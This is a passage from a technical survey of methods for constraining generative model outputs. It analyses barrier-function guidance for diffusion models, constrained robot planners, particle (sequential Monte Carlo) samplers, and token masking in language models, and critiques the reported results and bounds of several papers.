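and chooses ε_K large enough that h̃_K is at least zero wherever the noise happens to start. The allowance then shrinks to zero by the last step. The points with h̃_k ≥ 0 form a tube that contains the starting noise and narrows to the safe set. At each step of length Δt, the method requires

h̃_{k−1} ≥ (1 − αΔt) h̃_k, with αΔt ≤ 1.

Safety follows by induction. The first h̃ is at least zero by construction. If h̃_k is at least zero, so is the right-hand side, and therefore h̃_{k−1} is too. At the last step the allowance is zero, so h(x₀) ≥ 0.

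The correction itself has a simple form. Let y be the point that the model would move to next, including that step's random noise, and let n be the gradient of h at x_k. A straight-line approximation predicts the barrier at y. If the prediction falls short of the required value by s, the method moves to

x_{k−1} = y + s n / |n|²,

and if there is no shortfall it leaves y alone. This is the smallest move that satisfies the approximate condition. In geometric terms it projects y onto a flat surface.

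The proof assumes the exact condition, but the algorithm enforces the approximation. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the accumulated error. With random noise, the error in each step is of order Δt and the number of steps is of order 1/Δt, so smaller steps alone do not make the worst-case total vanish.

### Testing the bound on distribution shift

The paper also claims a limit on how far the corrections can move the outputs away from the base model. If d_k is the correction at step k and v_k is the variance of that step's noise, the claimed bound is

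KL(guided outputs ‖ unguided outputs) ≤ ½ × the average of Σ |d_k|² / v_k.

Each term is the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance and means |d_k| apart. It would be the right measure of a correction that the sampler computes before drawing the noise, because such a correction shifts the whole Gaussian. Here the sampler computes the correction after drawing the noise, so the correction can depend on it.

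A counterexample, which is not in the paper, shows that the bound is false. Suppose a one-step sampler's unguided output is a standard normal number, and outputs of zero or more are safe. With αΔt = 1, which the theorem permits, the method leaves positive values unchanged and moves negative ones to exactly zero. Half of the outputs are then exactly zero, a value that has zero probability under the base model, so the KL divergence is infinite. The claimed bound is ½ × ½ = 0.25. Even the base model conditioned on safety, which is the closest possible safe distribution, has a KL divergence of −log ½ ≈ 0.69 from the base model, which exceeds the bound.

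The same thing happens along the path of a longer sampler. Gaussian noise can always land a point on the wrong side of the flat surface, and the correction moves every such point exactly onto the surface, where the unguided step has zero probability of landing. The divergence between guided and unguided paths is therefore infinite, although the paper's formula usually gives a finite number. The proof fixes the noise and then compares two Gaussians, which is a mistake because fixing the noise fully determines the next point. Later noise may spread the points out again and make the divergence of the final outputs finite, but the paper derives its bound from the paths, so it doesn't establish a bound for the outputs.

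Tiny moves onto a surface are enough to make the divergence infinite, so an infinite divergence doesn't imply bad images. It does rule out repairing the sampler with importance weights on its paths. The unguided process gives zero probability to the corrected paths, so weights that target the base model's own safe paths would be zero for every corrected path and would keep only paths the method never changed.

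Choosing the correction before sampling the noise would give a finite penalty, but it could not guarantee safety, because Gaussian noise can be large enough to outweigh any fixed correction.

### A barrier that mostly rises

The rate α also matters more than one would expect from the safety proof. Gadginmath and colleagues use α = 0.5, so with 200 steps of length 0.005 the barrier is allowed to fall by at most 0.25% per step. Ordinary noise would often lower it much more. The correction cancels nearly all of each such fall but leaves the rises alone, so the barrier can ratchet upward.

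Suppose again that the base model's outputs are standard normal and the safe ones are above zero. Rejection sampling needs two tries on average, and safe outputs have a mean of 0.8. A simple sampler for this model replaces x by 0.975x + 0.222ξ at each step, where ξ is fresh standard normal noise, which leaves the normal distribution unchanged. The barrier is h(x) = x, so the straight-line approximation is exact. If we follow the guided sampler's average motion for 200 steps, a typical output ends up about seven standard deviations above the base model's mean, a region the base model produces less than once in a billion draws.

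The guided outputs in this example are off-manifold even though half of the base model's outputs are safe and importance weights would work well. Raising α to its maximum of 1/Δt would remove the ratchet, because the barrier's value could then fall to zero in a single step.

The ratchet matters less when denoising raises the barrier anyway. In one of the paper's tests, a model generated trajectories of the Lorenz system, a set of equations with chaotic solutions, and the barrier measured how well each trajectory obeyed them. The corrections were large at first and nearly vanished after the first 40% of sampling. In another test, a robot arm had to push a block without jerky movements. Over 100 episodes, the unguided planner broke the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode, while the guided planner never broke it. Both had a mean reward of 0.92.

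### One window in 500 bedrooms

In their main image test, Gadginmath and colleagues used a model of bedroom photographs and required every image to contain a specific window, 50 by 70 pixels, at a fixed position. Each pixel had its own barrier, equal to 0.005 minus the squared difference from the required colour, with more leeway near the edges. The base model would almost never draw that exact window by chance, so rejection sampling is impractical.

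The paper reports that all images met the constraint and presents this as confirmation of its theorem, but the theorem's condition cannot have held throughout. A pixel that starts outside its permitted range has h̃_K = 0.01. With α = 0.5, the exact condition would require at least 61% of that value, or 0.006, to remain at the end, but even a perfect match only reaches 0.005. The full compliance is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

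To see how the constraint affected the rest of the image, Gadginmath and colleagues masked the window and compared 500 guided images with 500 unguided ones. They repeated the test with four schedules for closing the tube. Diversity, measured by the Vendi score (roughly the effective number of distinct images in a set), fell from 7.35 without guidance to between 6.62 and 6.66 with it. They attribute this to the shared window, which suits some rooms better than others. That is plausible, since the exact target would lose some variety for the same reason.

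The masked FID was between 47.1 and 47.2 for all four schedules. The paper concludes that guidance preserved quality outside the window, but these scores show only that the choice of schedule made little difference. FID is biased upward on small samples, so even two batches of 500 unguided images would score above zero against each other. Without that score as a baseline, we can't tell how much of the 47 comes from guidance.

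Another test is evidence against the claim that most of the correction happens early, when it disturbs the image least. With time running from 1 (pure noise) to 0, switching the corrections off at 0.05 made no visible difference. Switching them off at 0.3 lost the fine lines in the window, and switching them off at 0.6 lost the scenery behind the glass. Coarse structure may be settled early, but the corrections have to continue almost to the end to control exact pixels.

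The method also depends on having a precise formula for safety. When Gadginmath and colleagues used image classifiers as barriers, the classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the correction did not activate.

In Stable Diffusion, the required window came out blurred and discoloured. The paper attributes this to the decoder, because several latent vectors can produce similar images. But the barrier measured the decoded image, so meeting it exactly would have produced the right window whether or not the decoder was invertible. More likely explanations are that the linear approximation fails for such a complicated network, or that no latent vector decodes to the window closely enough.

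### Constraining the predicted plan

A projection method moves a sample to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, often after every denoising step. Projecting after every step is stricter than safety requires, because only the finished plan has to be safe. Forcing a partly denoised plan around an obstacle can disrupt the denoising that would have turned it into a sensible route.

*DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts from an ideal problem that constrains only the final plan. It looks for the smallest push that makes every final plan safe, measuring the push by half its average squared size, added up over time. This quantity equals the KL divergence between the guided and unguided paths. So if the final plan is independent of the starting noise, the ideal push produces the exact target, with a KL divergence of −log P(S).

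Nobody can compute that push for a realistic planner, so DiRecT approximates it. At each step it takes the model's proposed noisy plan y and predicts the clean plan ẑ that y would turn into. It then searches for a plan z* that satisfies the constraints and stays close to ẑ, with an optional preference for short routes, and moves the noisy plan to

y + a (z* − ẑ),

where a is the share of the clean plan that remains at that noise level. After the last step, it returns z* itself. The final plan is safe by construction, provided that the solver finds a feasible one.

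The prediction ẑ is an average over possible plans, which is a weakness when a noisy plan could still pass an obstacle on either side. The average may run through the obstacle, and DiRecT then moves it to the nearer side. The ideal push would account for how likely each route is.

Giaretta and colleagues tested the method in broad and narrow layouts of a maze with extra obstacles. For each method and layout, they generated 100 plans between the same two endpoints, and a controller steered a ball along each plan. The constraints required plans to avoid the added obstacles and follow a simple model of how the ball moves. DiRecT and the projection method acted only during the second half of denoising. In the table, "safe" is the share of runs in which the ball hit no obstacle, and the score measures progress on the task.

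| Method | Broad: safe | Broad: score | Narrow: safe | Narrow: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.00 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.04 | 1.59 | 0.00 | 1.62 |
| Projection | 0.22 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| SafeDiffuser, original | 0.04 | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| DiRecT | 0.97 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 1.62 |

A run can count as safe without reaching the goal. In the narrow maze, projection has a safety rate of 0.78 but a score of only 0.16, a tenth of the unguided planner's, so most of the balls in its safe runs probably got stuck somewhere harmless. DiRecT is the only method in the table with both high safety and a high score. It took about 18 seconds per plan in the broad maze and 98 in the narrow one, compared with 0.3 for the unguided planner.

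DiRecT's developers ran this comparison, and they had to adapt the other methods to their own planner and add the model of the ball's motion. Some of the older methods became unstable under those extra constraints, and the general-purpose solver sometimes ran out of iterations. The low figures for SafeDiffuser are therefore for this adapted version. Its relaxed variant, designed to avoid local traps, did much better than the standard one but is reported only in the appendix. All 100 plans also share the same start and end points, so the results provide little evidence about other routes.

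Giaretta and colleagues compared DiRecT with a version that generates plans freely and projects them once at the end, in a test with many robots in one space. The comparison helps separate the benefit of repeated corrections from that of a final projection. With 20 robots circling a central block under the strictest speed limit, an average of 95% of DiRecT's joint plans satisfied every constraint, compared with almost none for the single projection. In most cases with fewer robots, the single projection did nearly as well as DiRecT under the loosest limit.

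The strict test favours DiRecT somewhat, because its solver ran at every step in the second half of sampling and took 127 seconds instead of 10. A fairer comparison would have given the competing method the same time to search for one good projection.

### Plans that run through walls

In the broad maze, every plan from projection and from all three versions of SafeDiffuser avoided the added obstacles. But when the controller followed these plans, 48% to 96% of the runs hit an obstacle. Giaretta and colleagues explain that the earlier methods often met the constraints by moving plans far from the training data, and that many of these plans went through the maze walls.

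The listed constraints did not include the walls. The planner had learned to avoid them only from its training routes, none of which crossed one. A correction based only on the new obstacles can push a plan through a wall, and the plan will still pass every check. A real ball following that plan hits the wall, leaves the planned path, and may run into the obstacle that the plan had avoided.

Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, call this kind of failure manifold rupture. They picture realistic plans as a curved surface, the data manifold, within the much larger space of all possible plans. Let d be a noisy plan's distance from the surface, F the part of the safety push that points directly away from it, C the largest possible size of the model's score, and R a term for the effects of curvature and noise. Their theorem says that if

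d (F − C) > R/2,

the expected squared distance from the surface grows at the next step, provided that the step is small enough. The score may point back toward realistic plans, but it is too weak to win.

In a test of 100 maze episodes, the safety push of SafeDiffuser-style guidance, when active, was typically 79 times as large as the score, and at its peak more than 4,000 times. This makes rupture plausible but doesn't verify the condition for it, because the measurement included not only the part of the push pointing away from the surface but also the part along it, which is harmless even when strong.

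Yang and colleagues also measured outcomes, which are more direct evidence. They used random start and goal positions and one unsafe region near a corner, and counted a run as successful only if the ball reached the goal without a collision.

| Method | Success | Hit a wall | Hit the unsafe region | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 52% | 26% | 21% | 0.7 s |
| SafeDiffuser, original | 36% | 40% | 23% | 40.7 s |
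| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.0 s |

SafeDiffuser's plans cleared the unsafe region by a small margin, but its runs entered the region slightly more often than unguided runs and hit walls much more often. As with DiRecT, the developers of a rival method ran the comparison.

Manifold projection is an obvious fix. It removes the part of each correction that points away from realistic plans, but it can help only if some realistic plan is also safe. If every route in the training data passes through the new obstacle, the remaining correction may never make the plan safe.

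Yang and colleagues avoid corrections during denoising by choosing a safe path first. Their method groups the states in the training data into a few dozen typical ones and links two of them if a recorded route went from one to the other. It then deletes the unsafe states and finds the best path through the rest, and the diffusion model fills in the motion between successive waypoints. The success rate was 80% when the path search considered only distance, and between 95% and 98% when it also considered how often each link appeared in the training data.

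How a planner fills in the motion between safe waypoints also matters. In a simulated walking task, Yang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with straight lines and smooth curves between the same kind of safe waypoints. The resulting plans kept the robot's body in permitted positions, with larger safety margins than the original plans, but did not produce a way to walk. Their task scores were at most 0.024, compared with 0.496 when the diffusion model supplied the motion.

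This approach keeps plans realistic but makes them less varied. For a given start and goal, the search always returns the same route, whereas sampling from the exact target distribution would keep the base model's full mix of safe routes. The method also doesn't guarantee safety, because it checks the waypoints but not the motion between them.

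## Particle methods that correct guided diffusion by reweighting

Guidance and hard constraints move a sample without accounting for how unlikely the move was under the base model. Sequential Monte Carlo accounts for this during generation by running many samples, called particles, side by side and giving each unfinished one a weight. It then copies particles with high weights, drops those with low weights, and continues. Naesseth and colleagues trace the method to the particle filters of the early 1990s, which estimated a changing state from noisy measurements. When the method is applied to a diffusion model, using more particles can bring a guided sampler closer to its target.

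### One round with five particles

Suppose the base model has partly denoised five images, and a classifier estimates their chances of ending up safe at 0.80, 0.40, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08. These estimates serve as weights. Divided by their sum, they become 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, and the ESS is

1 / (0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 2.9.

Resampling replaces the five images with five drawn from them in proportion to weight. On average, the first gets 2.5 copies, the second 1.25, the third 0.75 and the others 0.25 each. A common scheme, systematic resampling, randomly rounds each of these numbers up or down while keeping the total at five. One possible result is three copies of the first image, one each of the second and third, and none of the others. All five particles then have equal weight, and the fresh noise in later steps makes the copies differ.

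At the next checkpoint, each weight is the new estimate divided by the old one, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. A copy of the first image whose estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.88 gets a weight of 1.1. The third image gets a weight of 2.5 if its estimate rises from 0.24 to 0.60, although it is still less likely to be safe. When the weights along a path are multiplied, the intermediate estimates cancel and only the score of the finished image remains. Poor intermediate estimates therefore waste particles but do not change the final target.

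Particle methods can need far fewer samples than rejection sampling. Suppose one image in a million is safe, and six checkpoints each keep the most promising tenth of the particles. Rejection sampling needs about a million draws per safe image. A population of 1,000 keeps about 100 particles at each checkpoint, copies each one ten times, and can finish with 1,000 safe images. This works only if the early checks predict the final result and the copies diverge enough between checkpoints. With 20 particles, an average of two survive each checkpoint, and more than half of all runs lose every particle.

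### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) combines guidance with weights at every step. Its Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS) uses a look-ahead function h(x), which estimates the chance that a noisy image x will become one with the required property. If h were exact, a single particle guided by it would sample the target perfectly. TDS approximates the exact h by applying an ordinary classifier to the model's current prediction of the finished image.

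With one particle, TDS is the same as guidance with the classifier's gradient. With several, a step from x to x′ has the weight

[p(x′ | x) / q(x′ | x)] × [h(x′) / h(x)],

where p is the base model's probability for the step and q is the guided sampler's. The first factor penalises moves that the base model would be unlikely to make. If guidance shifts the average next position by d and the step adds noise sξ, where ξ is standard normal, the logarithm of this factor is

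−|d|²/(2s²) − d·ξ/s.

Its variance is |d|²/s², which grows with the square of the guidance strength. The second factor offsets most of this variation if the push follows the gradient of log h, because the random terms then cancel to first order. The remaining variance comes from the curvature of log h and from errors in it. If the sampler pushes γ times as hard but keeps the same h in its weights, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves variance proportional to (γ − 1)², so strong guidance leads to weight degeneracy.

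In two-dimensional tests with exact scores, the squared error of TDS fell in inverse proportion to the number of particles. Gradient guidance had a substantial error that did not shrink with more samples.

Wu and colleagues also tracked the ESS of 64 particles while generating a chosen handwritten digit. Weighting samples only at the end gave an ESS of about 6 for the base model, as expected if one sample in ten shows the right digit, and about 1 for guided samples. With TDS, which resampled at every step, the ESS rose toward 64 and then fell by half in the last few steps.

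The drop was worse when TDS had to complete a digit from its left half or upper left quarter. Its ESS fell to about 1 in the last 20 steps. An older particle method, SMC-Diff, kept a higher ESS throughout, but a classifier recognised the right digit in its completions less often. SMC-Diff's guarantee depends on the learned model reversing the noising process perfectly. A high ESS shows only that the particles match the target encoded in the weights, which may be the wrong one.

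Wu and colleagues suggest stopping TDS ten steps early and returning the predicted image, which avoids the drop and keeps slightly more variety. However, the drop reflects a mismatch between the last intermediate target and the final one, and stopping early does not correct that mismatch.

Wu and colleagues also raised the classifier's probability to a power γ in both the push and the weights. As γ rose, the classifier rated more images as correct. But one of the researchers inspected 640 images per setting and found that any γ above 1 lowered the share of correct, clean digits from TDS with 64 particles. They suspect that strongly pushed images leave the data manifold while keeping features that the classifier recognises.

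The convergence theorem requires a classifier probability that varies smoothly and is never zero. A hard constraint violates this condition, so it requires either a smooth substitute, which changes the target slightly, or a specially designed last step. Better look-ahead functions can also help with severe constraints. *Generative diffusion posterior sampling for informative likelihoods* (2025) reports that a new look-ahead function gives a higher effective sample size, particularly when the condition is an outlier under the base model.

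### Correcting classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance can also be corrected with weights. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derive them from the Feynman–Kac formula, which describes populations of particles that move and change weight. The sampler follows the usual guided score while the logarithm of each particle's weight grows at the rate

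(σ²/2) ω(ω − 1) |s_z − s₀|².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise added per unit of sampling time, ω is the guidance strength, and s_z and s₀ are the scores with and without the prompt. The sampler has already computed both scores, so the correction needs no extra network evaluations.

Particles gain weight where the two scores disagree. In Bradley and Nakkiran's bell-curve example, where guided samples cluster too tightly, the disagreement grows with distance from the centre. Outlying samples therefore gain weight, which restores the missing spread.

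The factor ω(ω − 1) is zero without extra guidance, 2 at ω = 2, and 48.75 at ω = 7.5. For a fixed set of paths, raising ω from 2 to 7.5 therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the log-weights by about 24. If the log-weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 at ω = 2, the ESS falls from 99% of the number of particles at ω = 2 to 0.3% at ω = 7.5. Real paths change with ω, so these figures are illustrative, but they show why a corrector that works at mild guidance strengths may fail at those common in text-to-image models.

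Weighted samplers with the same target can differ in how even they keep their weights. Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026), in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, study products of several models, each raised to a power, and vary how strongly the particles follow the combined score. In general, the rate at which a particle's log-weight changes includes a term proportional to the squared length of that score, which can be very large far from the data. Multiplying the score's usual contribution to the particles' motion by 1/B, where B is the sum of the powers, removes this term exactly.

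For classifier-free guidance, the powers are ω and 1 − ω, which sum to 1, so the corrector of Skreta and colleagues already uses this setting. The setting makes a difference when, for example, a developer multiplies two whole models and B is 2. If all the powers are positive, disagreement between the models can only lower a particle's weight, but guidance has a negative power, so disagreement raises the weight. Kim and colleagues prove that if the data are bounded, the rate is still bounded at each moment before the end of sampling, though the bounds may grow without limit as sampling finishes. They also caution that bounded rates don't guarantee the best samples, since other settings did better in some of their experiments.

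### Intermediate distributions that do not exist

These correctors require a target distribution to exist at every noise level. *On the Collapse of Generative Paths* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not exist at intermediate levels, even when the starting and final distributions are both valid.

Their example multiplies two bell-curve models and divides by two copies of a third. The result is a bell curve only if its inverse variance is positive. This equals the sum of the multiplied models' inverse variances minus the sum of the divided models' inverse variances. It is 0.67 at the start and 0.14 at the end, but −0.03 halfway through. At that point the density would increase forever with distance from the centre, so no probability distribution matches it. The sampler still returns samples, but it follows some other path and generally ends at the wrong distribution.

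For bounded data, such as images with a fixed range of pixel values, Lee and colleagues give a simple test. If model i has the power γᵢ and noise variance αᵢ², the intermediate distribution exists when

Σ γᵢ / αᵢ² > 0,

and does not exist when the sum is negative. In ordinary classifier-free guidance, both scores come from the same noise schedule and the powers add up to 1, so the sum is always positive. The danger arises when someone combines models with different schedules.

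Suppose a developer raises an image model's density to the power 1 + w and divides it by the w-th power of the density of a separately trained model of unsafe images. By the test above, the path collapses if the unsafe model's noise variance is less than w/(1 + w) times the main model's. At w = 1, the unsafe model's variance must be more than 50% lower than the main model's to cause collapse, but at w = 9, just over 10% lower is enough.

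The proposed repair, called ACE, raises one or more of the positive powers during sampling and returns them to their intended values by the end, so the final target stays the same. The weights include an extra term to account for the changing powers. On a synthetic checkerboard pattern, ACE reduced the error by a factor of four. It also helps when the sum is positive but close to zero, because the intermediate distribution is then very wide and the weights become unstable.

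### What more particles cannot fix

Strasman and colleagues split the error into a particle part and a bias part. The particle part shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The bias comes from the learned score, the step size, the look-ahead functions, and a starting distribution that only approximates fully noised data. For example, if the particle error is 0.20 with 16 particles and the bias is 0.05, increasing to 1,600 particles reduces the particle error to 0.02 but leaves the bias at 0.05.

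Errors made early in sampling can fade during later steps. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learned score pulls distant samples back toward the data. This assumption is hardest to verify in regions with few training examples.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, prove that TDS converges to its target even if its look-ahead estimates are poor. The two results are compatible because they measure error against different targets. Strasman and colleagues define the target using the true data distribution, while Wu and colleagues use the distribution that the finished model produces. In safety conditioning, the target is the reweighted base model, which already includes errors from the learned score and the step size. TDS therefore has no lasting bias, provided that its last weight uses the true classifier probability. The Feynman–Kac correctors lack this guarantee because their weight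 formula assumes exact scores and infinitely small steps.

### Variety under Feynman–Kac steering

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feynman–Kac steering. The base model can propose every step without guidance from the reward. A reward model scores the predicted finished image at a few checkpoints, so the reward doesn't need a gradient. The checkpoint weights give the right target if their product for a finished image is exp(λr). One option bases each weight on the change in score since the last checkpoint, like the ratios in the five-particle example. Another uses the highest score so far, which counts a high score again at each checkpoint, so the last weight has to divide out the excess. Singhal and colleagues found that using the highest score matched prompts better but could reduce variety.

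The experiments used two strengths with four particles, resampling every 20 steps during a 100-step run. In the table, variety is the average squared distance between the CLIP features of the four images. The prompt score comes from GenEval, a test of whether images show what the prompt describes.

| Model | Variety: base | Variety: λ = 2 | Variety: λ = 10 | Prompt score: base | Prompt score: λ = 2 | Prompt score: λ = 10 |
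|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.316 | 0.224 | 0.105 | 0.441 | 0.491 | 0.526 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.312 | 0.225 | 0.104 | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.522 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.295 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.510 | 0.559 | 0.578 |
| SDXL | 0.286 | 0.211 | 0.106 | 0.557 | 0.586 | 0.603 |

Using λ = 10 removes nearly two thirds of the variety. The weaker setting keeps more than 70% of the variety and still achieves 59% to 85% of the gain in prompt score.

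Some loss of variety is correct, because the exact target itself concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the reward weight λ increases (Mattar and Freedman, 2026, *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*). But a rough calculation suggests that four particles fell far short of that target at λ = 10. In a related test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average reward was 0.23 for a single image and 0.80 for the best of four. If rewards are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.55. Tilting with λ = 1 should then raise the average to 0.54, and the steered particles averaged 0.50. With λ = 10, the same calculation gives 3.3, which is above the reward model's maximum of 2, while the particles averaged only 0.81, about the same as the best of four independent images. Under the same assumption, plain importance sampling would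 need millions of base-model samples to reach the target at this strength.

The "base" sampler in these tests already uses classifier-free guidance at ω = 7.5, which the steering weights do not correct, so the reference distribution also differs from the plain model's.

### Many outputs from few ancestors

When particle methods fail under strong constraints, it is usually because the surviving particles descend from only a few early ones. Each output may look typical on its own, because the base model completed it normally, but the outputs share features that were set before their paths split.

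If the sampler draws each survivor independently in proportion to weight, two survivors have the same parent with probability equal to the sum of the squared normalized weights, which is 1/ESS. With four particles and an ESS of 3, that probability is 1/3. After four such rounds, the chance that two outputs still have separate ancestors is roughly (2/3)⁴, or 20%. About 80% of pairs therefore share an ancestor, even though an ESS of 3 out of 4 looks healthy in each round.

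Resampling hides weight degeneracy because it resets the weights, so even an effective sample size (ESS) computed just before each resampling step covers only the interval since the previous one. If the particles are never resampled, the weights accumulate over the whole run and the final ESS shows the degeneracy. Counting how many of the initial particles have surviving descendants would show the loss of diversity that resampling hides.

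This loss of variety can also go undetected in quality measures. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 1,000 classes. Taking all 16 from one TDS run gave visibly less variety than 16 separate one-particle runs, but the FIDs were almost the same, at 26.65 and 26.05 respectively. Because the set covers 1,000 classes, similarity within each class has little effect on the overall statistics.

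Resampling less often preserves more ancestors. Drawing particles independently loses some ancestors even when all the weights are equal, and after about 2N rounds on average, all N particles descend from a single one. Many samplers therefore resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold such as N/2. The appendix by Singhal and colleagues prints this rule backwards and skips resampling when the ESS is below the threshold, which would leave the most uneven weights uncorrected.

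The timing of resampling also affects variety, because copies made early have more steps in which to diverge. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 at λ = 10, concentrating the resampling in the first 30 steps raised the variety from 0.105 to 0.144 but lowered the prompt score from 0.526 to 0.481.

Taking one output from each of many independent runs also restores variety, although each run still has the error that comes from using a small number of particles. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (Minot, Friedensohn and Weber, 2026) used particle steering to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. For one target protein, steering at fixed intervals raised the share of designs that passed a separate computer check from 15% to 43%. The designs within each run became more alike, but different runs found different structures.

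Independent runs do not help if the proxy is wrong. When Minot and colleagues let particles compete across six protein frameworks, 53% ended up on one framework that the steering model scored highly, but none of those designs passed the separate check. Running the frameworks separately and using the second model's scores to decide which to continue reduced the problem.

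## Constraining text one token at a time

A language model gives every possible next token an explicit probability, so the exact rule for conditioning text fits on one line, and it is easy to see where each practical method departs from it.

### The exact rule

Let h be the text so far, a a candidate for the next token, and ha the text with a added. Let c(h) be the chance that the base model, continuing freely from h, ends up with a text that satisfies the constraint. Bayes' rule gives

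p(a | h, S) = p(a | h) × c(ha) / c(h).

A token becomes more likely if it improves the chance of a satisfactory ending, and less likely if it reduces that chance. The new probabilities add up to one because c(h) is the average of c(ha) over the base model's next tokens. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels the intermediate values of c and leaves p(x)/P(S), the restricted base model. A sampler that followed this rule would never have to reject a draft. For a graded safety score, the same rule gives the reweighted distribution if c is the average score of the finished texts.

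Computing c is the hard part because it is an average over every possible ending. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why there is no general shortcut. A program can handle a grammar's small rules separately, but a neural network's probability for the last token can depend on every token before it.

### What a mask leaves out

Most systems use a mask instead. At each step, the mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

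q(a | h) = p(a | h) / α(h) if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise,

where α(h) is the total base probability of the permitted tokens. Developers use masks to make models write valid computer code or data files, with a parser that checks whether each candidate token leaves any valid ending possible. A mask can also enforce a list of banned words.

A mask replaces c(ha) in the exact rule with 1 whenever c(ha) is above zero, so it treats a token that leads to a valid ending one time in a million the same as one that always does.

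Suppose a text can start with token A or token B, and the base model finds them equally likely. Only 1% of the continuations of A satisfy the constraint, perhaps because A opens an insult that nearly always ends in a banned word, while 99% of the continuations of B do. Under the exact rule, A comes first 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 1% of the time. Under a mask, A comes first half the time, because both tokens can still lead to a permitted text. After A, the mask blocks the 99% of continuations that violate the constraint and forces one of the remaining 1%.

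If all the blocking happens at the second token, masking makes the permitted texts that start with A a hundred times as likely as under the base model. Exact conditioning only doubles the probability of each permitted text, since 1/P(S) is 2. The exact conditional distribution is close to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.7, and rejection sampling draws a sample from it in two tries on average. The masked distribution has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the base model, and half of its outputs are texts that the base model would rarely write.

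The error grows with the number of such choices. If a text contains ten independent choices, 90% of texts from the exact target avoid A every time, but only one in 1,024 masked texts does.

A permitted text's probability under masking is p(x) divided by the product of the α values at each step. Masking is therefore exact if that product is the same for every permitted text. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that masking guarantees a valid text but does not in general sample from the conditioned model.

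### How far masks miss in practice

Park and colleagues tested the A and B problem on a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a constraint. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With the mask, 30% of the strings ended in 1, because a string that starts with 0 can only become 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same grammar for a model that assigns equal probability to both digits at every step. Each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

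Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask. After generating each text, it improves its estimate of c by working backwards through the text and subtracting the probability of all the endings that the mask blocked. The estimates start too high and fall toward the true values, so sampling becomes exact in the limit.

They tested ASAp on 36 problems, most of them small programming tasks, drawing 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each. On the programming tasks it roughly halved a measure of squared error relative to masking, but on some problems the KL divergence had barely improved after all 2,000 samples. The effect on correct answers was mixed. On one string-editing problem ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12, but on another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and masking produced 363.

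According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, so it performs much like rejection sampling when there are many possible errors. ASAp is therefore a poor fit for most safety constraints, since a harmful message can usually be worded in many ways.

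Özgü and colleagues estimate c in advance. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unconstrained texts, recorded whether each finished text was valid, and trained a small model to predict validity from the parser's state and the candidate token. During generation, the sampler multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction. Averaged over 14 grammars for short logical formulas, the KL divergence of the exact target from the method's distribution was 0.16 for masking, 0.04 for a version of the correction that ran about as fast as masking, and 0.35 for ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples. On four database queries, the same correction came closer to the target than masking on three but did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined tables.

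These figures may well understate masking's error. The comparison covers only the valid texts that appeared in 1,000 samples from the base model, and it rescales each method's probabilities to sum to one over those texts. It therefore leaves out any probability that masking gives to texts the base model rarely generates.

### A format with no room for reasoning

A mask can make answers much worse even when the samples come almost exactly from the target distribution. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with answers in JSON, a standard data format. It compared requesting the format in the prompt, enforcing it with a mask, and letting the model write an unconstrained draft before the masked answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

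| Model size (parameters) | Format requested, no mask | Mask | Free draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute the losses to low values of α. They show that the masked distribution's KL divergence from the base model equals the sum of log(1/α) over a text's tokens, averaged across masked texts. The opening symbols of a JSON object make this sum large, because the model would normally begin with a sentence.

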